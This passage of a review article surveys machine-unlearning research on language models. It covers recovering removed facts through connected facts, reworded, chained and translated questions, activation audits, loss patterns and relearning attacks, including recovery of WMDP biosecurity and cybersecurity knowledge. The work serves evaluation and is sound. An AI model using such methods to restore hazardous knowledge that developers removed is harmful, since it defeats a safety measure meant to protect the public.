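These models are small and old. The two in the table scored about 0.1 or more higher in accuracy than the two smaller ones, GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models better capturing how facts relate. If they are right, much larger models might do better still.

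### Real facts and larger models

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied real facts that models had learned in ordinary training. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they chose 200 target facts each from a database built largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about facts that could connect the target's subject to its object in up to three steps. They gave the facts it still affirmed to OpenAI's o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly those facts implied the target. Their effectiveness score is the relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so a score of 1 means the target is no longer deducible.

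In one case the model had unlearned that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. These two facts make the removed one likely without proving it, since the owner could have hired a different architect for that building. Wu and colleagues' strict rules would miss evidence like this.

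Taking supporting facts into account lowered effectiveness by at least 20 per cent in most settings, compared with testing the target fact alone. Some of the largest falls came from methods that had barely worked to begin with, such as a 74 per cent drop from 0.027 to 0.007. Only two of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format scored above 0.6 on the target alone while leaving at least 80 per cent of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Effectiveness fell even in these two fairly successful cases, from 0.702 to 0.534 (24 per cent) and from 0.690 to 0.585 (15 per cent), but by much less than in many of the other settings.

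A developer could also find and remove the supporting facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. In their example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can be deduced from the fact that they have the same father.

DUMIC starts from the subject of the target fact and questions the model about related people and things until it finds paths to the object. It also decodes names that appear in the model's intermediate activations but not in its written answers, which raised the number of valid paths for Gemma from 828 to 1,376. Another language model then checks that the facts on each path imply the target. Lastly, DUMIC solves a minimum-cut problem to find a set of facts whose removal breaks every path. To spare the facts that the model holds most firmly, it chooses the set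 with the lowest total confidence.

Wang and colleagues chose the 100 target facts with the most supporting paths and compared three forget sets. The first contained only the targets, the second added every supporting fact the search had found, and the third added only those in the minimum cut. For Qwen, the sets contained 100, 616 and 236 facts. In the table below, the number before each slash measures how far unlearning broke the supporting paths, with 1 meaning all of them. The number after it is the share of answers that stayed the same on 30 nearby facts per target that do not support that target.

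| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and all supporting facts | Targets and minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain-set training | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain-set training | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

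The best compromise is NPO with the minimum cut on Qwen, which broke most of the paths and changed about 11 per cent of the answers on nearby facts. Unlearning only the targets changed 5 per cent, and removing every supporting fact changed 39 per cent. The results on Gemma were worse. Gradient ascent got a perfect score because it wrecked the model, which also scored zero on a reasoning test. When gradient ascent was used with the minimum cut, many paths survived.

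On Qwen, gradient ascent scored 0.799 even when the model was trained to forget only the targets, probably because targets with so many supporting paths belong to the same few families and support one another. Wang and colleagues also tried target-only unlearning with 236 examples, as many as the minimum cut had, and the score rose from 0.799 to 0.871 for gradient ascent and from 0.555 to 0.716 for NPO with retain-set training. The larger forget set could therefore explain about half of the improvement in the last column for Qwen, and choosing the right facts seems to explain the rest.

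The method also works less well as the number of targets grows. Averaged over five unlearning methods, the score fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search missed a larger share of the paths to the additional targets, so those paths were left uncut.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) introduces a benchmark meant to separate leakage from collateral damage. Its facts come mainly from Wikidata, a public database, and its questions test each target directly, in paraphrase, in reverse and through chains of facts. The facts that the model should keep are about the same subject but cannot be used to deduce the target. If the target is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, his birthplace can count as a fact to keep, but the place where he received the prize cannot. The benchmark therefore does not penalize a method for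 removing a fact that would reveal the target.

GONE's forgetting score is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Gradient ascent on Mistral 7B raised the score from 0.253 to 0.985 for direct questions but lowered it from 0.364 to 0.322 for reversed questions, which the model answered slightly better than before.

Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, combines NPO with training that preserves ten facts closely related to the target. On Mistral it scored 1.000 on direct questions, 0.999 on chained ones and 0.562 on reversed ones. The high scores don't establish deep unlearning in Wu and colleagues' sense, because GONE tests whether the model completes the chain, and the facts NEDS preserves may include some from which a person could deduce the target.

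### Whether connected facts are harder to remove

A fact with many connections offers more routes back to it, so one might expect it to be harder to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that this depends on the unlearning method. They study knowledge entanglement, which is how closely a fact is connected to the rest of what a model knows. To estimate it, they linked people, places and things that appear together in the Harry Potter novels, and did the same for Wikipedia articles on US senators from 2000 to 2010. A question's entanglement score is

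$$\sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

where freq(*n*) is how often the question mentions the name *n*, and hops(*n*) is the number of links from *n* to the nearest central figure. A question that names one central figure and one person two links away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Shah, Hu and Le tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models were more often correct on questions with higher entanglement scores, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.51. After a version of WHP that trains the model to give generic answers, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on retained material, it was negative for every combination of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the models were now least likely to recall the most entangled facts. The researchers suggest that these facts share parameters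 with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages them repeatedly.

Even the strongest negative correlation explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in recall, so entanglement is a poor guide to whether any particular fact will leak. The score also reflects the wording of a question more than the fact behind it. To test for a causal effect, the researchers rewrote low-scoring questions to name more people or things. Recall rose from 0.11 to 0.69 after WHP and fell from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent. But naming more people also gives the model more clues, which could explain the rise after WHP. The gradient ascent results are puzzling too, because recall before any rewriting was 0.37 for high-scoring questions and 0.13 for low-scoring ones, the reverse of what a negative correlation would predict.

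### Traces of the target, or knowledge in its own right

These experiments show that people can often recover a removed fact from facts left behind. But the comparison with drug testing faces a serious objection, because supporting facts usually have sources of their own. The body makes a metabolite from the drug, so if the dose in the previous section's equations is zero, the amount of metabolite is zero too. In Wu and colleagues' example, however, the model learned who Wyatt's father is from a separate question and answer, and it would have learned this even if the training data had never mentioned Camila's child.

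A supporting fact is therefore no evidence that the model ever held the target. A metabolite specific to cocaine shows that someone took cocaine, but a model that names Xavier as Wyatt's father may never have been trained on the fact about Camila. If a developer retrained the model on every fact except the target, it would still hold both supporting facts. This would be perfect unlearning under Zhang and colleagues' definition, which takes retraining as the standard, but a failure under Wu and colleagues' definition.

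The objection doesn't cover every supporting fact. "Wyatt's mother is Camila" also implies the target, but it is the same fact in reverse, so a model that keeps it has lost only one way of stating the answer. The difficult cases involve facts like the marriage and the father, which are each harmless alone and came from another source.

One answer is that it doesn't matter where such facts come from. Wei and colleagues define unlearning by what a strong adversary could infer from the model's answers. If Camila wants nobody to learn from the model who her child is, she gains little if it won't name Wyatt as her child but will name her husband and say that Wyatt is his son. The same goes for a developer who wants to keep people from assembling instructions for a weapon.

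The other answer is that these facts are legitimate knowledge, and removing them damages the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing particular training data from removing what a model has generalised from other data. Suppose a developer deletes all of one person's records and retrains the model. A user who types in that person's address and demographic details might still get correct information about that person's health, because the model has learned from the records of similar people.

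A developer who tries to remove everything that might lead back to a target also has no clear place to stop. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could keep an image model from producing Spiderman by removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. The same difficulty arises in Wei and colleagues' opening example, where a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still contain the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. To block the deduction, the developer would have to remove a correct description of the mountain or a piece of general geology.

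Database researchers face the same problem and have proposed a precise limit on what can still be inferred. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, require that after a deletion nobody can infer more about the deleted value than they could have before it entered the database. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, illustrate the problem with an employee who wants her salary band deleted. Her record still gives her level, and everyone else at that level is in band B4, so anyone can guess hers. Under the proposed limit, the other records can stay, because they would have allowed the same guess before the company entered her salary. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) proposes a similar limit, based on whether the deleted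 data influenced other stored information. A summary written from the deleted record would have to be deleted too, but facts collected independently could stay.

Removing supporting facts can also reveal information. In the salary example, a person's team and job title might predict the band only for employees in band B3 or above. If the system hides someone's team and title to protect them, anyone who notices the gap learns that the person is probably in B3 or above. A language model with one couple's relatives missing from an otherwise complete family tree might reveal information in the same way, though none of the unlearning experiments above tested for this.

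As with other traces, the right answer depends on what the developer promised. Someone who asks a company to delete a record has little reason to expect the model to also lose what it learned about other people from other sources, especially when removing that knowledge could also remove many unrelated facts. A developer who leaves such facts in place can fairly claim to have removed the record, but not that nobody could work out its contents from the model. To support that broader claim, the developer would need to test for deduction and state which rules and how many steps the test covered.

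## Removed facts that come back when the question is asked another way

Someone can deduce a removed fact from facts left behind without the model ever stating it. A model that fails a direct query may also state the removed fact when asked another way. The argument's third premise, that direct queries miss some traces, depends largely on how often asking another way recovers the fact.

Lizzo and Heck list access paths to the same information, ranging from paraphrases to adversarial extraction. Three kinds require only typing a different question: rewording it or using an alias, going through a chain of facts, and switching to another language or script.

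A score on reworded questions means little by itself. If a model answers 30 per cent of them correctly after unlearning, a tester also has to know how many the original model answered correctly, because the new wording may be harder. A comparison with a model retrained without the removed facts also helps. Most studies so far include only one of these comparisons.

### Rewordings and aliases

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, one of whom, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, writes French literature. The researchers removed him from a model with ULD, a method that trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracts the assistant's predictions from the original model's. When they then asked which genre he was most known for, the model's answer was travelogues. When they asked for which genre he was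 best recognised, its answer was French literature.

On average, however, Llama 2 7B scored lower on TOFU's paraphrased questions than on the originals after the researchers applied any of 13 methods to make it forget ten of the authors. In the table below, the number before each slash measures overlap with the right answer, and the number after it is the probability the model gave to that answer, both out of 100.

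| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 39.6 / 14.6 | 35.8 / 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 73.2 / 83.4 | 46.0 / 60.2 |
| NPO | 71.0 / 84.4 | 47.3 / 61.5 |
| Task vector | 68.3 / 78.7 | 45.4 / 59.8 |
| ULD | 94.5 / 97.8 | 49.7 / 64.0 |

Fine-tuning favours the exact wording, so the paraphrases were probably harder to answer before unlearning too. They still elicited the facts, since the unlearned models assigned the right answers about five times the probability that the reference model did. But the original questions had already shown that the methods failed, so a developer who used only direct queries would not have overestimated how much was removed.

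The pattern was similar for facts from the Harry Potter novels. Overlap with the right answer was 87 to 100 on the original questions and 84 to 98 on reworded ones, compared with a little over 40 for the reference model.

Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of question that change more than the wording. If the model has unlearned that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, they ask for the son of Charles Philip Arthur George (an alias), for William's father (a reversal), and for the birthday of Charles's son (one further step). After gradient ascent, overlap with the right answer was 92 for aliases, 84 for reversals and 99 for the further step, while the reference model scored about 50 on all three. The reference scores for aliases and reversals match to two decimal places on every measure, although the questions differ, so one set may be a copying error.

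The researchers' own method, PERMU, adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the name in a question, so that the model fails to recognise the subject. It then trains the model towards the answers it gives with the noise added. PERMU worked much better than the other methods on TOFU, but the scores for aliases, reversals and the further step were still 88, 77 and 86.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) extended the study to 15 methods in the version of *Erasing Without Remembering* published at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics. They again found that unlearned models recall paraphrased answers. They use the term "implicit knowledge" for what the reworded, alias, reversed and further-step questions bring out. PERMU improved the forgetting of this knowledge by 40.73 per cent at best, and the typical gain is smaller.

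### Questions that go through a chain of facts

Researchers call "Who wrote the book about Jack Torrance?" a two-hop question because the model has to connect Torrance to *The Shining* and then *The Shining* to Stephen King. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" requires only the second hop.

To write such questions for any target, Shah and colleagues first map what the model knows before unlearning. They ask it about King and turn its answers into triples, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). Next they ask about each new name, and then about the names in those answers. The map would soon become unmanageable, so each step adds only a fraction *α* as many names as the step before. If the first step adds *b* names, the total after *d* steps is

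$$N = b\,\frac{1-\alpha^{d}}{1-\alpha}$$

With *α* = 0.8, the average map for a person in RWKU had about 58 names after one step and 141 after three. The researchers also use the model to check whether two names refer to the same person or thing and to identify which triples are relevant to King. They then follow paths through the map to write one-, two- and three-hop questions, and sample 100 of each.

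With this procedure, the questions cover what this particular model knew, and nobody has to write a benchmark by hand. It works less well for specialised subjects. Shah and colleagues point out that models struggle to answer consistently on expert topics such as those in WMDP, so the map would miss much of what a developer might want to remove.

They tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B:

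| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before unlearning | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Mean accuracy after unlearning | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Share of the original accuracy that remains | 20% | 28% | 40% |

After unlearning, accuracy rose with each hop added to the question for all 12 methods. The increase from one hop to three ranged from about 10 to 26 percentage points and was largest for task vectors. The longer questions were not easier, since the original model did worse on them. The averages were nearly the same for two other models, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2 8B, and for Llama on TOFU's invented authors.

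Shah and colleagues also replaced the connecting names in two-hop questions with aliases. Mean accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.4 per cent, a small increase that appeared with every method. Prompting the models to work through the question step by step made no difference.

The comparison between one, two and three hops has some weaknesses. The researchers sampled questions of each length separately, so the questions do not ask for the same fact by three routes. One three-hop example asks who is married to the author of the book about Jack Torrance, and the answer, Tabitha King, is a neighbouring fact. The researchers also report keeping only questions that the original model could answer, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 84.1 per cent on three-hop questions. Without a retrained reference model, nobody can tell how many answers after unlearning were guesses.

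Direct questions may still be good enough for choosing between methods. The 12 methods ranked similarly on this test and on RWKU's own questions, with a correlation of 0.87. A developer looking for the best available method may therefore pick the same one on either test, even if the simpler test overstates how much each method removes.

### Why chained questions might survive

Shah and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the answer in different layers for the two kinds of question. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. They copied the activations from each layer into a second prompt, which made the model repeat whatever name the activations represented. Stephen King appeared in the middle layers on the one-hop question, while on the two-hop question *The Shining* appeared in the early layers and King only later. If unlearning mainly disrupts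 the middle layers, the model could still retrieve King in the later ones.

The evidence for this is thin. It rests on the running example about King, which the researchers chose because unlearning had worked on the one-hop question and failed on the two-hop one. They call the result qualitative and leave a quantitative analysis to others. They also place the second hop somewhere between layers 12 and 32, which includes much of the middle of the model. A stronger test would disrupt particular layers and check whether each kind of question can fail without the other.

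In an earlier study, *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) found an even larger difference between direct and chained questions. In their example, Elon Musk asks a developer to remove his data, and the model may then fail to name Tesla's chief executive but still give that person's birthplace when asked where Tesla's chief executive was born. They used NPO, combined with training on the retain set, to make Llama 3.1 8B unlearn single facts. The share of direct questions for which the correct answer was the model's top prediction fell from 99.2 to 66.8 per cent, but for chains that included an unlearned fact it fell only from 98.1 to 90.0 per cent. The share also fell by 2.9 points for chained questions about retained facts, so only about five points of the 8.1-point drop reflect the unlearning itself.

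Choi and colleagues propose blocking such questions with MUNCH, a system that splits a question into steps and has the original model answer each one. MUNCH refuses to reply if the unlearned model is too uncertain about any of the answers. This filter may keep a user from getting the fact, but the developer has to keep running the original model, which still contains it.

### Six forms of indirect question

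In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian and colleagues tested a wider range of indirect questions, and their results are much more mixed. They used six forms of reasoning, six unlearning methods, and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The facts came from Wikidata and the Harry Potter novels. For each form they calculated

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

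They call this forget quality, a name TOFU uses for an unrelated p-value. A loss of 100 per cent means the model no longer answers any of the questions, and a negative loss means it answers more of them than before. The table averages the loss over the 18 combinations of model and method. The last column counts the combinations in which the loss was smaller for that form of question than for direct questions.

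| Form | Example | Mean loss | Forgot less than on direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What is Louis Joseph's country of citizenship? | 44% | – |
| Chain | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | 43% | 10 of 18 |
| Rule applied to a case | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? | 36% | 12 of 18 |
| Other name for the same thing | A question that replaces the subject with an alias | 47% | 11 of 18 |
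| Shared property | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 53% | 5 of 18 |
| Elimination | If the Minister is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | 39% | 12 of 18 |
| Reasoning back from a failed result | If all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and X won't, what follows? | 34% | 12 of 18 |

Across all six indirect forms, the models forgot less on indirect questions than on direct ones in 62 of 108 cases, more in 45 and the same amount in one. The mean loss was 42 per cent for indirect questions and 44 per cent for direct ones. On this evidence, an indirect question is only slightly more likely than a direct one to bring back a removed fact.

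These averages hide large differences in both directions. On Qwen3-14B, PALU, which flattens the model's probabilities for the most likely words at the start of a sensitive answer, removed 80.4 per cent of accuracy on direct questions, but accuracy rose slightly on questions that required the model to reason back from a failed result. Gradient ascent on the same model removed only 29.3 per cent of accuracy on direct questions but 84.0 per cent on the questions that required reasoning back.

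Results for plain chains, the form closest to Shah and colleagues' questions, were almost evenly split between bringing back more than direct questions and bringing back less. With NPO on Llama, chains brought back more, with a loss of 60.6 per cent against 71.9 per cent on direct questions. With task vectors, the loss was larger on chains for all three models. On Qwen3-32B, it was 76.8 per cent on chains and 69.0 per cent on direct questions. A chain fails if any of its links fails, so unlearning that damages related facts or general reasoning can hurt chained questions more.

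The two studies also build their chains differently. In Shah and colleagues' standard example, the chain ends at the removed person, and the extra hop gives the model another clue to that person. Qian and colleagues' example about Louis Joseph goes through his French citizenship and ends at Europe. A model can guess a continent fairly easily, but it can also fail at either step. This difference in the chains may explain part of the disagreement, although the methods and their settings differed too.

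Some of the six forms are poor tests of whether a fact remains. The example about Dumbledore's students contains both of its premises, so a model can conclude that X is not his student without knowing anything about Dumbledore, and a correct answer after unlearning is not a leak. In some cases, unlearning also made a model much more accurate. Llama's accuracy on applying a rule to a case rose by 55 per cent with a method that shifts the model's attention away from key words. Unlearning can't have taught it the facts, so the score must also reflect something else, such as how readily the model gives an answer.

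Individual figures also need some caution. Qian and colleagues write that PALU achieved 93.0 per cent forget quality on Llama, but when they break the results down by question form, they report 21.0 per cent for direct questions and at most 80.6 per cent for any other form.

### Other languages and scripts

A translation changes every word of a question but leaves the fact the same, so it is in some ways a cleaner test than a chain. Lizzo and Heck's cTOFU translates TOFU's questions into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each version and found that 93 to 99 per cent preserved the facts. Lizzo and Heck then used their own method, UNLEARN, to make models forget 20 authors in one language, and tested the models in the others. UNLEARN identifies the part of a model's weights that holds the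 targeted material and subtracts it.

By Lizzo and Heck's threshold of p > 0.1, Llama 3 passed TOFU's test after unlearning in English when tested in English (p = 0.257), Italian (0.249), Spanish (0.197) and Hindi written in the Latin alphabet (0.174). It failed when the same Hindi sentences were written in their native script (0.0396), so the script alone changed the result.

The p-values make the difference between English and Hindi look larger than it is. With 400 questions, they correspond to a maximum gap between the unlearned and reference models' curves of about 0.07 in English and 0.10 in native-script Hindi. Before unlearning, the gap was about 0.3 in both. Most of the effect therefore carried over to Hindi, but not quite enough to pass the test. Some of the effect in Hindi may also be damage to the model's general ability in the language, because Llama's general performance in native-script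 Hindi fell by almost a third, while its performance in English hardly changed.

Removal carried over much less well in the other direction. After unlearning in native-script Hindi, Llama passed in that script but failed in every other version, including Hindi in the Latin alphabet. In Italian, the p-value was below one in a million, and the gap shrank only from about 0.3 to 0.2.

Across the three models, unlearning in English passed 9 of 14 tests in other languages or scripts. It passed all six in Spanish and Italian but failed all four in native-script Hindi and Chinese. Two of the five failures come from Mixtral, which could barely answer in Chinese before unlearning, so they are weak evidence about removal.

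Lizzo and Heck explain the pattern by separating the weights into a part that all the languages share and smaller parts specific to each one. Removing the shared part made the model forget in every language, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. This is stronger evidence than the layer analysis of chained questions, because they changed the model and observed the result. However, they tested only one unlearning method and only invented facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning.

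A developer might respond by unlearning in several languages at once. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, tested this with 200 invented people and 19 questions about each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers in eight languages and then unlearned some of the people in all eight. Afrikaans and Spanish served only for testing. For each pair of languages, they took the facts the model failed to give in the first language and calculated the share it still gave in the second:

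$$ps(l_1, l_2) = \frac{\text{facts missed in } l_1 \text{ but answered in } l_2}{\text{facts missed in } l_1}$$

With NPO, the average share in the other training languages was 15 per cent when the model had to forget 1 per cent of the people, 37 per cent when it had to forget 3 per cent, and 31 per cent when it had to forget 5 per cent. In Afrikaans and Spanish the share was lower, at 10 to 15 per cent. The figures for the smallest forget set are the least certain because it contained only two people, or 38 questions.

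The results depend heavily on which language is tested first. Of the facts the model missed in English, it still gave 7 to 17 per cent, on average, when asked in another training language. For facts missed in Tamil, the range was 17 to 44 per cent. The measure also counts facts that the model could never give in the first language, so the high Tamil figures may partly reflect weak Tamil rather than incomplete removal. The English figures are therefore a better guide to what a developer would miss by testing in one language.

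### How far direct queries overstate removal

The third premise is true as stated, because direct queries miss some traces. It would be false if it claimed that indirect questions usually reveal more. Adding hops revealed more for all 12 methods in Shah and colleagues' study, but chains revealed more in only 10 of Qian and colleagues' 18 cases, and paraphrases revealed more in none of the 13 comparisons on TOFU.

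The size of the error varies just as much. Unlearning appears to remove about 80 per cent of the model's original accuracy on Shah and colleagues' one-hop questions, but only about 60 per cent on their three-hop questions. In Qian and colleagues' results, the average difference is only two or three points.

A developer who wants to rule out a leak cares more about the worst form of question than the average one. Across the 18 combinations of model and method in Qian and colleagues' results, the loss on the worst of the six indirect forms was on average 33 points smaller than the loss on direct questions. In 17 of the 18, at least one indirect form showed a smaller loss than the direct question. That count means little, since chance alone would produce about 15 if all seven kinds of question tended to show the same loss, but chance is a less convincing explanation for a gap of 33 points.

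The question form that reveals the most remaining knowledge also depends on the unlearning method. It was often elimination for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, whereas PALU on Llama removed 78.6 per cent of accuracy on elimination and made the model better at applying rules. A laboratory can detect cocaine use for longer by testing for benzoylecgonine instead of the drug itself. These experiments found no equivalent for unlearning, because no single form of indirect question was reliably better at revealing remaining knowledge than the direct question.

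## Information left inside the model when no question retrieves it

The tests so far all depend on what a model answers. A model that answers no questions about a removed fact may have lost it, or the fact may still be in the weights but suppressed. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then inspect the model or train it further.

By the strictest standard, knowledge is absent only if nobody could learn anything about the forget set from the weights by any means. No one can check this directly for billions of weights, so researchers measure narrower things: what can be read from the model's activations, how its prediction error changes around the forgotten text, and how easily the knowledge returns after a little training.

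### What the activations reveal

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured how much a model's activations still reveal about which texts were in the forget set. Their main results use TOFU's invented authors and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The audit has four steps:

1. Label each text 1 if it belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not.
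2. Run each text through the original model and the unlearned model, and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Train one simple classifier on each model's activations to predict the label, with a penalty whenever the two classifiers disagree.
4. Calculate how far their shared predictions reduce the uncertainty about the label.

If *Y* is the label, *B* the original model's activations and *U* the unlearned model's, the residual information is

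$$I_{\cap} = H(Y) - \min_{f_1(B)=f_2(U)} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\right]$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* before looking at the activations, and the bracket contains the two classifiers' remaining errors. The classifiers have to agree, so the audit counts a signal that exists only in the original model as unlearned information rather than as information left in the model. Both quantities are in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.

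| Method | Forget quality, Llama | Unlearned bits, Llama | Residual bits, Llama | Residual bits, Gemma | Residual bits, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
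| Retrained reference model | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

If half the texts came from the forget set and the classifiers erred equally often in both directions, 0.41 bits would correspond to labelling about 86 per cent of the texts correctly, 0.08 bits to about 67 per cent, and 0.002 bits to about 53 per cent, which is close to guessing. The retrained model's score suggests that the classifiers are not just recognising the forget-set authors by what the texts say about them. If they were, they would do well on that model too.

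On Llama, all five methods would pass TOFU's own test at either of the usual thresholds, including gradient ascent, which left the most residual information. On Gemma, NPO had a higher forget quality than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but left about three times as much residual information.

The unlearned and residual bits should add up to the same total for every method, because every method starts from the same original model. On Llama, however, the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. That discrepancy of 0.26 bits is larger than most of the differences between methods, though smaller than the gap of 0.33 between gradient ascent and RMU. The audit is therefore better at separating the extremes than at ranking the methods in between.

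It also measures only whether a question was in the forget set. Detecting from the activations that a question about Basil Al-Kuwaiti was in that set doesn't reveal which genre he writes in. Goel and colleagues describe the residual figure as a lower bound because they used simple classifiers, and a better one might extract more.

They also use the classifiers to decide when a model should decline to answer. If the classifiers put the probability that a question belongs to the forget set at *p*₁ for the original model and *p*₂ for the unlearned one, the risk score is

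$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,\bigl(1-|p_1-p_2|\bigr)$$

A question about one forgotten author's writing style had probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 and a risk of 0.82. A question about another author's popular book had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.17, so its risk was only 0.12. Declining to answer the risky questions raised RMU's forget quality on Llama from 0.72 to 0.83. Like MUNCH, this filter works only if the developer keeps the original model running.

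### How the loss behaves around forgotten text

Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, look at a model's loss, or prediction error, on texts close to a forgotten one. They make 15 variants of a sentence by replacing some of its words, or pieces of words, with similar ones. They measure the model's loss on the original and each variant, and summarise the results in 14 numbers, such as the average loss, its spread and the largest jump. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses these numbers to sort sentences into retained, forgotten and holdout (text the model was not trained on).

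The losses on the original sentences overlapped between the three groups, so testing those sentences alone could not separate the groups well. Variants of the sentences helped, because the loss hardly changed across variants of forgotten sentences but varied more across variants of the others.

Cohen and colleagues score the classifier by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen forgotten text above a randomly chosen text from the other groups, so guessing gives 50 per cent. It averaged about 80 per cent across their experiments, and about 71 per cent when they reworded the texts. Scores varied widely between benchmarks. The classifier scored about 95 per cent for RMU on WMDP, but only 54 to 58 per cent when SimNPO had removed ten of TOFU's authors, and 57 to 59 per cent on the Harry Potter books in MUSE.

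The high scores on WMDP may partly reflect differences between the texts. WMDP has no holdout set, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set. With most methods, the classifier told that set apart from the others almost perfectly, but it might also do this if the test questions read differently. Running the same classifier on the original model's losses would show how much of the score is due to unlearning.

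A flat loss is also better evidence of the unlearning than of remaining knowledge. Someone who finds it can infer that a text was probably in the forget set, as in a membership inference attack, but can't tell whether anyone can recover the text.

### Training on some facts and testing others

A relearning test briefly trains an unlearned model and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. The simplest version trains the model on the removed facts themselves, which makes the result ambiguous, because a model that then answers questions about those facts may simply have learned them again.

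Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced a control for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* As Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the tester divides the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible, unlearns both, retrains the model on one part, and tests it on the other. The facts might be dates of historical events, since knowing one event's date doesn't reveal another's. If the model regains dates that were not in the retraining data, it must still have held them. According to Xiao and colleagues, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88 per cent for leading unlearning methods.

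Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, show why the control matters, using two-layer networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network learns to respond when all the inputs in at least one of several groups are on. Each group, such as inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15, stands for a concept. The researchers made the network forget one group, then trained it for 60 rounds, either on that group or only on the others. They counted the concept as recovered once the network recognised it 80 per cent of the time.

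| How the network lost the concept | Trained on the removed concept | Trained only on other concepts, no shared inputs | Trained only on other concepts, some shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Always recovered, median 7 rounds | 46% recovered | 83% recovered |
| Task vector | Always recovered, median 10 rounds | 83% recovered | 100% recovered |
| New network trained to imitate the old one on the other concepts | Always recovered, median 17 rounds | 0% recovered | 6% recovered |

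The new network started from random weights, so it is the closest here to a retrained reference model. It still learned the removed concept when the researchers trained it on that concept, though more slowly than the other networks. Recovery in the first column is therefore weak evidence that a network had kept anything. When the researchers trained only on other concepts, most of the unlearned networks recovered the removed concept, but the new network almost never did.

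Xiao and colleagues applied the same kind of control to RMU on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy on the part of the forget set that they held back from the new training.

| Removed knowledge | Original model | After RMU | After training on the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Biosecurity (WMDP) | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |

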